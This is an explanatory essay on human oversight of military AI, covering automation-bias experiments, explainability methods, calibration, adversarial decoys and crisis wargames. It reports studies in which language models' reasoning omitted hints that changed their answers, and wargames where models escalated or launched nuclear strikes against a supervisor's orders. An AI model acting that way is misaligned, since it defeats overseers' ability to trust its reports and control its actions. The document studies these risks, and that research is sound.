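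The paper states that the researchers counted only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets with five images each, four-ninths of them with AI advice, would produce about 524 trials with advice of any kind. That is almost exactly the number counted, which suggests that the count included advice that agreed with the first answer. A true rate of aversion would cover only people who started with the wrong answer, heard the right one and refused to change. The paper shows that cadets accepted wrong advice less often than civilians, but not that either group had a strong aversion to right advice.

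The reasons for the cadets' advantage are uncertain. The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets three years later, after chatbots had made AI and its mistakes familiar to millions of people. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft images had not changed and that the average person's understanding of AI probably had not changed much either. This is hard to reconcile with the nine-country study, in which modest differences in background were associated with different levels of reliance. The cadets also all came from one country, while the civilians came from nine.

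Training is a plausible explanation, since West Point teaches all its cadets about AI. Cadets were more worried than civilians that AI is dangerous, and less inclined to believe it is more accurate than people. But the researchers had no untrained cadets for comparison, and the academy may attract or select people who are harder to mislead. The Defense One headline *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* therefore goes further than the evidence. Horowitz told the outlet that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

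Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the researchers described the adviser as well tested and 4.6% when they described it as not well tested. Whether the adviser was a machine or a person made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but in this experiment the description did not predict whether the advice was right. Relying on such descriptions would help officers whose armed force describes its systems accurately and could mislead those whose force oversells them.

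### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, comes closer to the decision a commander makes than a quiz on identifying aircraft, where a mistake harms nobody even in the imagined scenario. Yahli Shereshevsky, the lawyer who argues that targeting software erodes restraint, conducted the study with Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech and Michael Gross of the University of Haifa. They rebuilt the interface and functions of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting, then ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

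Participants judged proposed strikes based on intelligence from either the AI system or human analysts. Shereshevsky reports that they were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from humans, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. When they gave participants more detailed information, the difference in approval disappeared. Such "explainable AI" features also led participants to evaluate the system's recommendations more thoughtfully, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

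This is the most direct evidence against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes. The study used a large sample of military personnel and an interface that imitates a real one. At West Point, by contrast, cadets treated human and machine advice almost alike. The stakes may explain the difference, because the cadets only had to name an aircraft, while the Israeli participants had to consider who would die.

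A difference in approval rates does not show which group judged better. Preferring the human analysts was sensible if they deserved more trust than the software, but otherwise participants may have trusted people too much. Many supporters of meaningful human control would welcome what researchers call aversion, if it means extra caution about a machine's recommendation when many civilians are nearby. Participants could also have approved recommendations from both sources carelessly, even if they approved the machine's less often.

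Closing the gap is also good only if the recommendations are sound. Source data could help an officer notice that a recommendation rests on one old phone record, but it could also make a wrong recommendation look well researched. A commenter on Schneier's post who had read the article says that the second experiment showed participants three pieces of source data for each strike. The commenter also reports that men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If so, participants' own biases affected their decisions, regardless of who or what had supplied the intelligence.

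Another commenter wondered whether knowing that researchers were watching made participants more careful than the personnel who reportedly approved targets in Gaza within seconds. Shereshevsky urges caution about a single study and wants researchers to find out when people lean towards automation bias and when towards aversion.

### Labels on a gunner's screen

Participants in the aircraft task and the Israeli experiments received a recommendation, but vision AI can influence a soldier less openly, through its labels. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested such labels on 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024.

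Each trainee played a gunner who controlled a remote weapon from a shelter 500 metres away and had to protect soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. The trainees watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared near the soldiers. They clicked a mouse to shoot, but their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. The stranger carried a weapon in some clips and a camera or phone in others. The researchers added correct labels to some clips, incorrect labels to others and none to the rest.

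The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether trainees made the right decision. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees trusted their own eyes more than unfamiliar software. A simpler explanation, which they acknowledge, is that they had warned the trainees that the labels could be wrong.

Converted into percentages, the published estimates for one set of clips imply that in the sharper versions trainees chose correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when the stranger had a camera. They shot at many people their orders told them to spare. A correct label could have prevented some of those mistakes, so ignoring the software could do harm.

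The study is too small to rule out that labels make a difference. For the same sharper clips, the estimated effect of a correct label was zero, but the margin of error means that such a label might have raised or lowered a 50% chance of being right by about ten percentage points. An effect of that size would matter to an army that makes thousands of such decisions.

### Leaving the overseer one option

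Some designers would guard against human error by removing options that software classifies as dangerous. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) examined how this affects a person's sense of responsibility. Their 274 online participants supervised a civilian delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather or a broken camera. In each emergency, participants saw a list of six actions and had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. Some participants could choose from all six, while for others an AI greyed out all but four, two or one.

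In nine emergencies, the AI never removed the correct action. In the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants with only one option felt much less responsible for that crash than those with two, four or six options, who did not differ significantly from one another. The number of options accounted for about 36% of the variation in the ratings, by a rank-based measure. Participants with one option did not blame the developer more, so some of the sense of responsibility seems to have disappeared rather than shifted. Sparrow feared that this would happen to responsibility itself.

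The same people also decided faster and made better decisions than the other groups, which is unsurprising because the AI had left them only the right answer. Reducing the choice from six options to two had no such benefit, so the software in this experiment improved performance only when it left the overseer nothing meaningful to decide.

A commander who receives a single proposed target is in a similar position, except that rejecting a strike can save lives. In the experiment, rejecting the only option could not save the drone, and participants with one option rejected it in just 22 of about 700 decisions. "Approve or reject" may therefore be a real choice for a commander who has the time and information to use it. Faas and colleagues measured only how responsible people felt, which does not settle whether a court should punish them. Someone who feels less responsible may also check less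 carefully, but the experiment did not test this.

### Effort and the kind of mistake

The largest relevant experiment outside defence suggests that the amount of work needed to disagree with a machine's advice matters. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people in the United States to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Each person saw ten tables and marked each figure correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the suggestions and deliberately included errors. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion.

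Half the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who only had to click, but they also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. That trade-off is reasonable for a spreadsheet. In targeting, the two mistakes have very different consequences. A system that lets an officer approve with one click but requires a written reason for refusal would push people towards accepting wrong suggestions, which can kill civilians.

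Participants caught 82% of typing errors and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors they could detect only by applying the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. Checking a target can also require applying rules, since software may correctly identify a truck while a person still has to decide whether the law allows an attack on it. If the pattern holds for targeting, reviewers would notice a misread image more often than a misapplied rule, though officers and lawyers know their rules far better than these participants knew emissions accounting.

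People spent an average of about 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not, so rushing alone does not explain the missed errors. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants did not help. It also made no difference whether the AI's first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, so a few early mistakes were not enough to make people wary.

Among the 1,230 participants who had completed a survey about their attitudes to AI a week earlier, those who distrusted AI did better than those who liked it. Armed forces should be careful about choosing reviewers on this basis, because most of the scored suggestions were wrong. Rejecting every one would have earned 57%, not far below the average score. The sceptics also rejected more of the correct suggestions, so they might have done worse than the enthusiasts with a system that was right 95% of the time.

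### Differences from a real targeting cell

In the two aircraft studies, participants had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. That probably protected them, because they had looked at the evidence for themselves and had a judgment to defend. A commander using targeting software usually sees its recommendation first. Armed forces could also make reviewers record their own judgment before the machine's answer appears, but this would use up some of the time the software is meant to save.

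The machines in these experiments were also wrong far more often than a usable targeting system would be. Participants in the aircraft task received wrong advice about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. The rates of automation bias measured in these experiments may therefore be too low for a system that is nearly always right. Hawley thinks people cannot reliably supervise that kind of system.

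Participants in these experiments worked only briefly. Cadets spent a median of 12 minutes on the survey, and the Australian trainees watched a few minutes of video. A reviewer in a war may assess hundreds of cases in a day, and at that volume even a low error rate has consequences. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a system recommends 200 targets and 20 are wrong. At the rates in the West Point regression, cadets would approve one or two of the wrong targets and civilians about four. If all 20 involved a misapplied rule and reviewers caught 31% of them, as in the emissions study, they would approve about 14. Tired reviewers might approve more, but these experiments do not show how quickly performance would decline.

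Participants also had no superior demanding faster approvals, no comrades under fire and no career to protect. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing orders could require personnel to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who obeyed might follow bad advice without automation bias, and better training for that officer would not solve the problem. The researchers suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory. Such a test could include a commander who has already promised results to a superior.

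The least studied mistake is failing to notice something that the software never flagged. Kahn and colleagues could not measure it, because participants who received no advice had no chance to reconsider. The Australian clips without labels come slightly closer to measuring it, and trainees did no worse on them. But each clip showed one stranger walking into view, and the trainees knew to watch for a threat. An analyst searching a city depends on software to pick out which of thousands of objects deserve attention. To test for the mistake in those conditions, researchers would have to include a launcher, or a family sheltering beside one, in hours of video, make sure the software did not flag it, and record whether the analyst noticed it.

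## Whether deep-learning outputs can be explained in the time available

An officer who knew why software had labelled a vehicle "launcher" might catch a mistake they would miss if they saw only the label. Deep-learning software does not supply such reasons by itself, so researchers have developed *post-hoc explanations*, in which a separate method or the model itself explains an output afterwards. These help an officer only if they are accurate and there is time to use them.

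### Why nobody can read a network's reasons

Suppose a radar aircraft has imaged a vehicle at the edge of a wood. A neural network receives the image as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. The first layer multiplies these numbers by *weights* set during training, adds up the results and passes the totals through a simple function. The next layer does the same with the first layer's outputs. After dozens of layers, the network produces a score for each vehicle type in its library, and the screen shows the highest, "launcher, 0.94".

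Anyone with the weights can repeat this arithmetic, but an officer would not recognise any of it as a reason. An image classifier may have tens of millions of weights, and the largest language models have hundreds of billions. No single weight stands for "has a launch rail", because training spreads each pattern across many weights and uses each weight in many patterns. Engineers call such a network a *black box* because people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot tell from its inner workings why a given input led to a given output.

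A network can give the right answer for a bad reason. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a network on a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles, and it identified 99.1% of the test images correctly. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and trained the network again on the remaining frame of ground, 16 pixels wide. It still identified the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The training and test images share the same backgrounds, so the network can often identify the vehicle from the ground alone.

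On a newer set of images, of 40 civilian vehicle types, the network scored 96.8% on images withheld from training but taken in the same places, and 22.8% on images from new places. A version that saw only the vehicles scored 30.8% in the new places, so the background had been misleading the full version. A launcher detector with this flaw could pass its trials and fail as soon as an army moved it to another front.

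### Heat maps

A heat map colours the pixels that most influenced a label. In the basic version, software takes a fraction of a second to calculate how much the launcher score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. In a simple example from Adebayo and colleagues' *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), a score equals w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are inputs, and the influence of each input is its weight, w₁ or w₂.

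For the vehicle by the wood, the map might highlight the vehicle's rear half. The officer then knows where the influential pixels are but not what pattern they formed, since a launch rail, a crane or a shadow could all produce the same highlight. The basic map also shows only how the score responds to small changes in the image. If the score is already near its maximum, a slight change to the rail may barely affect it, and the map will make the rail look unimportant.

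Some heat maps hardly depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues showed this in 2018 with two tests. In one, they compared a trained network's maps before and after replacing its weights with random numbers. In the other, they compared maps from a normal network with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. A map that looked much the same either way could not be explaining the network's decision. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, lists guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM as methods with this fault. Such maps can still look convincing if they trace the outlines of objects.

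*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later qualified this result by showing that the outcome depends on the task. When each image held several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation passed the test. Designers have also built networks with explanation in mind, and in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) the heat maps of one such network changed greatly when its weights were randomized. A map that passes the test reflects the network's training but may still mislead about a particular image.

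Heat maps have uncovered faults in classifiers. Shaya describes an earlier study by Heiligers and Huizing, who applied heat maps to a radar classifier with 97.6% accuracy and found that it relied on the background for six of the ten vehicles. They could compare maps across whole classes of vehicle, whereas an officer with a single map that highlights both the vehicle and the trees has much less evidence to judge by.

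### Approximating the network around one image

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, treats the network as a sealed box and experiments on it. The software divides the image into patches and makes hundreds of copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out. It runs the network on every copy, then fits a simple formula to the results, giving more influence to copies that resemble the original:

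launcher score ≈ a starting value + the sum of the weights of the visible patches

The patch weights are the explanation. If the patch with the rail has a large weight and the patches with trees have weights near zero, the label seems to be based on the rail.

SHAP, a related method, uses a rule from game theory for dividing the winnings of a team among its players. A patch's share, called its Shapley value, is the average amount by which the score rises when that patch joins the others, over every order in which the patches could join. With only two parts, vehicle and background, the rule is short:

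vehicle's share = ½ × [(score with vehicle alone − score with neither) + (score with both − score with background alone)]

Suppose, with invented figures, that the launcher score is 0.10 with neither vehicle nor background, 0.70 with the vehicle alone, 0.60 with the background alone and 0.95 with both. The vehicle's share of the 0.85 rise is then 0.475 and the background's is 0.375. The background would account for 44% of the rise, which would be a clear warning to an engineer. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used Shapley values to measure how much different regions of a radar image, including the background, contributed to a classifier's decision. In *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023), which divides the image into vehicle and background as in this example, the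 background's share reached about 56% in the worst of the models compared.

Both methods depend on how the network responds to images unlike those it was trained on. Shaya cites an experiment by Belloni and colleagues in which a trained classifier's accuracy fell from 98% to 33% when the backgrounds were removed from its images. But Shaya's own network reached 98.5% after training on vehicles without backgrounds, so Belloni's result may partly measure how a network reacts to unfamiliar images. Using grey patches instead of black ones can also change the explanation of the same label.

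An image with 50 patches has about a quadrillion possible selections of visible patches, so the software tests only a small sample, and two runs may rank the patches differently. LIME's formula also adds up separate contributions, so it can miss a feature that matters only in combination with others, such as a rail that indicates a launcher when it is on a truck but not when it is on a building site.

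### Reasoning written by a language model

A language model that accepts images can explain its label in sentences, for example that a vehicle is a launcher because it has eight wheels and a raised rail. This is the easiest kind of explanation for an officer to understand. But the model generates the text one piece at a time, choosing each piece from those it calculates are likely given the image, the instructions and the text so far. Nothing in this process guarantees that the text describes what produced the label.

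Researchers test *faithfulness*, meaning whether an explanation reflects what drove the output, by planting a known cause. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions, then asked them again with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. Some hints said that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and others that the model had chosen it before. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in 69.7% of these. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models.

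The models' explanations acknowledged the professor's opinion in only 53.9% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and the answer the model had supposedly given earlier in only 35.5%. Both influences have close military equivalents. A report fed into a targeting system might mention that a senior analyst already thinks the vehicle is a launcher, or that the system labelled it one yesterday. If the system's explanation then discussed the vehicle's wheels and rails but left out the analyst's opinion, the officer could mistake the analyst's guess for independent confirmation.

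The figures depend heavily on the method. When Young judged the same cases with a different procedure, the overall rate rose to 82.6%. Chen and colleagues had found in 2025 that the model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time, compared with 74.8% in Young's test. Young's hints were more explicit, which may have made the models more likely to mention them.

To save time, a display might also show an officer only the final answer and leave out the model's working, which could be the only place where the real influence appears. In a cruder keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' working but in 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

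Evidence on images is less encouraging. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) found in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* that models rarely mentioned subtle biases in images, but mentioned explicit biases in text more often. Some models also reasoned correctly and then abruptly changed their answer, which software could flag as a warning sign.

Interpretability researchers try to bypass the text by examining the network's internal activity. They can train a *probe*, a small classifier that detects a particular influence from the numbers inside the network. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which probes predicted, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would use a hint. These predictions were as accurate as those of another language model that read the full reasoning, and the probes did better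 still once the reasoning was complete. A probe works fast enough for a targeting display, but whoever trains it needs examples and must know in advance which influence to look for, so a probe for analysts' opinions would not reveal that the network had relied on the trees.

### Decisions against the clock

Depending on the model, a typical piece of reasoning on Young's questions was 827 to 3,818 tokens (words or parts of words) long. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need two and a half to eleven and a half minutes to read it, while the commander in The Cove's invented scene has ninety seconds.

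Checking many outputs quickly is also hard when there are no explanations to read. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's weaknesses or concentrate on borderline cases.

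*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) measured how time pressure affects people's reliance on AI. In the larger experiment, 316 members of the public spent 20 minutes choosing medicines for imaginary sick aliens by following written rules. An AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a workable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Each recommendation came with a short explanation. Half the participants saw a timer that allowed 60 seconds for each alien, though nothing happened if they exceeded it.

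| | Accuracy, without and with a timer | Seconds per decision, without and with a timer | Agreed with the AI when its advice was not the best, without and with a timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 66%, 51% | 86, 44 | – |
| Advice shown at the start | 77%, 74% | 76, 41 | 41%, 59% |
| Advice shown after a first answer | 79%, 76% | 79, 55 | 36%, 44% |

Time pressure made people much more likely to accept inferior advice when they saw it at the start. But it lowered their accuracy by only 3 points when they had advice, compared with 15 when they didn't. Both sides of the debate over military automation can cite this experiment, because a hurried officer may do better with imperfect software than without it, but catch fewer of its mistakes than an officer with more time.

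The 59% figure somewhat overstates the danger, because it includes workable medicines that a busy person might sensibly accept. The same researchers found no significant rise in a smaller experiment, in which 159 people worked with and without the timer in turn. People who had worked with the timer kept their faster habits without it, which made the two conditions harder to compare. If officers do the same, a unit that learns to approve targets quickly in an emergency may keep doing so when it has more time.

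Trained professionals behaved differently in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), in which 35 clinicians had to decide within a time limit whether simulated injured children needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. They worked with no support, with an on-screen summary of the patient's condition, or with the summary plus recommendations at the end, a quarter of which were wrong. Compared with no support, the summary and recommendations together multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 1.8, which would raise a 50% chance to 64%. The summary alone did not help significantly, though the study was too small to rule out a benefit.

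In 134 of the 408 decisions with a recommendation, clinicians had answered and moved on before it appeared. When they did see it, they usually kept their original answer. Clinicians who had chosen the wrong answer and then saw the right one switched 15 times and kept their answer 51 times. When they had chosen correctly and then saw wrong advice, they switched twice and kept their answer 29 times. The 51 refusals to switch are a clearer sign of algorithm aversion than the West Point figures. The recommendations came without reasons, so the experiment doesn't show whether an explanation would have persuaded more clinicians.

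### Better decisions or more confidence

Several recent experiments separated the effect of an explanation from that of the advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants became more accurate when they saw the AI's answer. Adding explanations made them more confident but no more accurate. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations written by a language model made people rely more on its predictions, whether right or wrong, so overall accuracy did not improve. Persuasive explanations also slowed people down, which would matter a great deal in a command post.

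Explanations can also take attention away from the evidence. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked the eyes of people reviewing staff rosters. With explanations on the screen, the reviewers looked more at the explanation and less at the roster. They welcomed the explanations, but neither their confidence nor the number of suggestions they accepted changed significantly. An officer who reads an explanation instead of examining the image would lose an independent check.

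Explanations do not always raise people's confidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations had no effect on confidence, but people were more confident when the AI expressed high certainty. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, describes a study in which explanations of individual outputs did no better than a plain confidence score.

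*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) suggests a reason for the exceptions. Its reanalysis of two earlier experiments found that explanations reliably helped people spot deceptive writing but did little to help them judge whether a text was positive or negative. In the second task, the explanations added almost nothing to what people could already get from the text and the AI's answer. By the same logic, a heat map that highlights a vehicle in plain view would add little, but a warning that the AI's label depends on the trees could change the decision. The Israeli experiments on displayed source data measured how often people approved strikes, so they don't show whether decisions improved.

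These were mostly low-stakes civilian tasks, and officers trained to use a particular kind of explanation might benefit more from it. But given these results, armed forces have little reason to assume that adding an explanation to a screen will make a hurried approval more careful.

### Confidence scores, abstention and testing in advance

An officer can read a confidence score in a second. The score is useful if it is *calibrated*, meaning that about nine in ten vehicles scored at 90% are launchers. A network's raw scores are often not calibrated. Engineers can correct them by running the network on labelled images it was not trained on and grouping the results by score. If only 800 of 1,000 vehicles with raw scores near 0.94 were launchers, the screen should show 80% for scores in that range.

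The correction can fail when the *base rate* (the share of examined vehicles that are launchers) changes. Suppose half the vehicles in the test were launchers, and a displayed probability of 90% was accurate. In a district where only one vehicle in a hundred is a launcher, the same image would support a probability of about 8%, but the screen would still show 90% until somebody recalibrated the software.

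Software can also *abstain*, giving no label when its confidence is below a set level, and pass the image to a person. If it examines 2,000 images a day and abstains on a tenth of them, analysts will need nearly 17 hours to review those 200 at five minutes each. Lowering the confidence level saves analysts time but lets more doubtful labels through.

Abstention is least dependable for objects missing from the software's library, because the network may still give a known label a high score. Shaya tested a related problem by training a network on images of most vehicle types from a new viewing angle, but leaving out that angle for a few types. When the new angle was 45 degrees from the nearest training images of those few types, the network's accuracy on them was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when it had no images of any type from the new angle. It labeled most images of them as types it had seen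 from that angle. An army that updates its library for enemy launchers but not for civilian crane trucks could therefore make the software more likely to misidentify the trucks.

Testing in advance can find such faults without using any of the officer's ninety seconds. Shaya recommends that developers publish a network's accuracy on backgrounds alone and on vehicles alone, beside its overall accuracy. One network, trained on about 180,000 radar images, matched the 99.1% overall accuracy of Shaya's main network but scored 79.2% on backgrounds alone, against the main network's 73.3%. Its greater reliance on the background was not visible in the overall score. Shaya also argues that developers should report the difference in viewing angle between training and use. Average accuracy was 57% at a difference of 15 degrees, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Commanders could use results like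 these to limit where and how their forces use the software.

Logs make it possible to explain an output later, when there is no hurry. A useful log would include the original image, the exact version of the network, the score, what the screen showed and how long the officer looked at it. After a mistaken strike, investigators could run the same network on the same image, cover the trees and see whether the label changed. That would partly make up for the lack of written criteria like Patriot's. Investigators can also use the log to determine whether other units should stop using that version.

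### Automating the confident cases

If confidence scores are reliable, software could decide the clear cases and leave people more time for the doubtful ones. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) tested this idea on fact-checking in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. They first asked 1,501 people to judge 30 statements each, alongside a calibrated estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o of the chance that the statement was true. People did worse than the AI when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, and better in between. At an estimate of 50%, people were right 62% of the time.

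Agarwal and colleagues then compared several ways of dividing the work, with 2,000 new participants.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its estimate | 74.9% |

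The best policy did better than either people or AI working alone. Showing people the AI's estimate in doubtful cases added almost nothing, since an uncertain estimate contains little information. When people saw confident estimates, they gave their own opinions too much weight and spent less time checking. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best policy would send people 13.9% of cases and reach 86.7% accuracy, compared with 86.4% for the AI alone. If people made every decision with the AI's help, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

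This is a serious challenge to the belief that human approval always makes a decision safer. It applies best to tasks that stay the same, such as recognising fast missiles over open sea. The method assumes a calibrated AI, and changing conditions in war can destroy calibration without anyone noticing. Shaya's network lost three-quarters of its accuracy when the scenery changed. If its confidence scores had stayed high, the policy would have accepted many wrong labels without human review, because it removes people from the cases where confidence is high. Participants in the fact-checking experiment also learned the truth after each statement. An army may never find out what was inside a vehicle it destroyed, so it has fewer results to use in correcting the scores.

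An enemy makes this worse by choosing the software's inputs. Nobody wrote the fact-checking statements to deceive GPT-4o, but an army that captures or imitates the other side's classifier can adjust a decoy until the software labels it a launcher with high confidence, or disguise a launcher so that it is confidently labeled a farm truck. Either trick removes the case from the group that people examine. Also sending analysts a random sample of high-confidence cases would help them detect such tricks, but it would use up some of the time the policy saves.

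The two kinds of mistake also have different costs. If striking the wrong vehicle is C times as bad as missing a launcher, a strike reduces the expected harm only when the probability of a launcher is above

C / (C + 1)

For C = 19, that is 95%. The approach of Agarwal and colleagues can take such harms into account. A force could let software discard vehicles that almost certainly are not launchers, while a person examines every vehicle the software proposes to strike. That would protect civilians better than automating both decisions, though a well-disguised launcher would still escape.

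### Human judgment as a black box

Defenders of automation reply that people are opaque too. Nobody can read a gunner's reasons from the gunner's brain. People often misreport what influenced them, and the sailors on the Vincennes even misreported what their screens showed. People's confidence is no more reliable than software's, since 29% of the statements that fact-checkers rated as definitely false were true. Armies trust soldiers because they have trained and tested them, and could judge software in the same way, by how often it is wrong. Similarly, doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain.

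The comparison is partly fair, but people and software fail differently. Investigators can question a soldier, compare the answers with other evidence and hold the soldier responsible. Every copy of a network may mistake the same decoy for a launcher on the same day, which is less likely among soldiers because they differ from one another. A drug trial predicts later results because future patients' bodies resemble those in the trial, but a classifier may be moved from desert to forest within a week, where earlier tests may not predict its performance.

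Reliability may well matter more to the officer than an explanation of each label, but engineers need some understanding of the network to know where it will stay reliable. Testing the radar classifier on backgrounds alone would have warned them that it might fail on new terrain. Engineers can run that test months before a war, but an officer with ninety seconds can only apply the limits the engineers set.

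## Crisis games with people and with language models

Deciding how to answer an attack is a much broader task than labelling a vehicle, because it depends on what another government wants and how it will react. Researchers can't experiment on real crises, so they use wargames, in which players take the roles of officials and respond to invented events. In recent years they have also given those roles to language models, because armed forces have begun testing them as advisers.

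### Games with human players

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), from the American research organisation RAND, describes a game in which people commanded forces in a conflict where both sides had AI and autonomous systems. Players chose how much autonomy to give their forces and used that choice to signal resolve. The speed of the systems led to unintended escalation. This is worrying because the level of autonomy that best signals resolve may also leave the least time to correct a mistake.

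RAND also concluded that crewed forces may deter an opponent better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. It calls the study exploratory. The designers of such a game decide how fast the imaginary machines react and what those machines mistake for an attack, so the result shows that automated forces could draw players into a wider fight under those assumptions, but not how often this would happen.

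In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran experimental crisis games with national security professionals, varying only whether an opponent had shot down a drone or a crewed aircraft. Players who had lost a drone were less inclined to escalate, and a separate survey experiment supported the finding. Lin-Greenberg calls this "remote-controlled restraint".

An earlier version of the paper also argues that states use force more often when they can send drones instead of crewed aircraft. This could offset the lower chance that each incident escalates. For example, if drones doubled the number of armed incidents and halved the chance that each one escalated, the number of escalating crises would stay the same.

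The game resembles a real case from 20 June 2019, when Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, a large and expensive surveillance drone. Relations between the two countries were already tense. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) credits the absence of a crew with preventing a wider war. President Trump said he had called off a retaliatory strike because it might have killed 150 people, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. Software could have made the same distinction only if someone had thought to include it beforehand.

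### The first games with language models

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, all now several generations old. In each game, one model controlled eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Some countries wanted to change the world order and others to preserve it. Each day, every country could send messages and choose up to three other actions from a list of 27, ranging from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. A separate model then described the consequences.

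Rivera and colleagues sorted the actions into six levels of severity and gave each one a score of

2^x − 4

where x runs from 1 for de-escalation to 6 for nuclear attack. A peace offer therefore scores −2, a violent but non-nuclear attack 28 and a nuclear attack 60. A country's escalation score for a day is the total for its actions.

All five models escalated at the start, even in a scenario that began without an attack, and none de-escalated significantly over the 14 days. They also built up their armed forces, although they could have chosen to disarm. In the scenario without an initial attack, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10.15 to 26.02.

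GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. In the same scenario, nuclear attacks made up 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions, an average of 1.2 attacks per game of nearly 600 actions. GPT-4-Base, a version that OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm, used nuclear weapons in about 7% of its actions. Its written reasoning for one attack included "We have it! Let's use it."

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that found similar behaviour in 12 later models, including nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's orders.

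Neither result shows whether people would have done better in the same game. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared people with language models in a different game. The latest version of the paper covers 214 national security experts in 48 teams and three models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The version presented at a conference in 2024 covered 107 experts in 21 teams and left out GPT-4o, so both sample sizes appear in later discussions.

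The teams advised the US president during an imagined confrontation in 2026 between an American aircraft carrier group and many Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. They first recommended rules for opening fire and for using a new AI-enabled weapon. Whatever they recommended, they learned that the president had let the weapon fire automatically and that a misfire had killed Chinese militia members. They then had to plan the next response. In separate games, each model simulated whole teams of experts facing the same choices.

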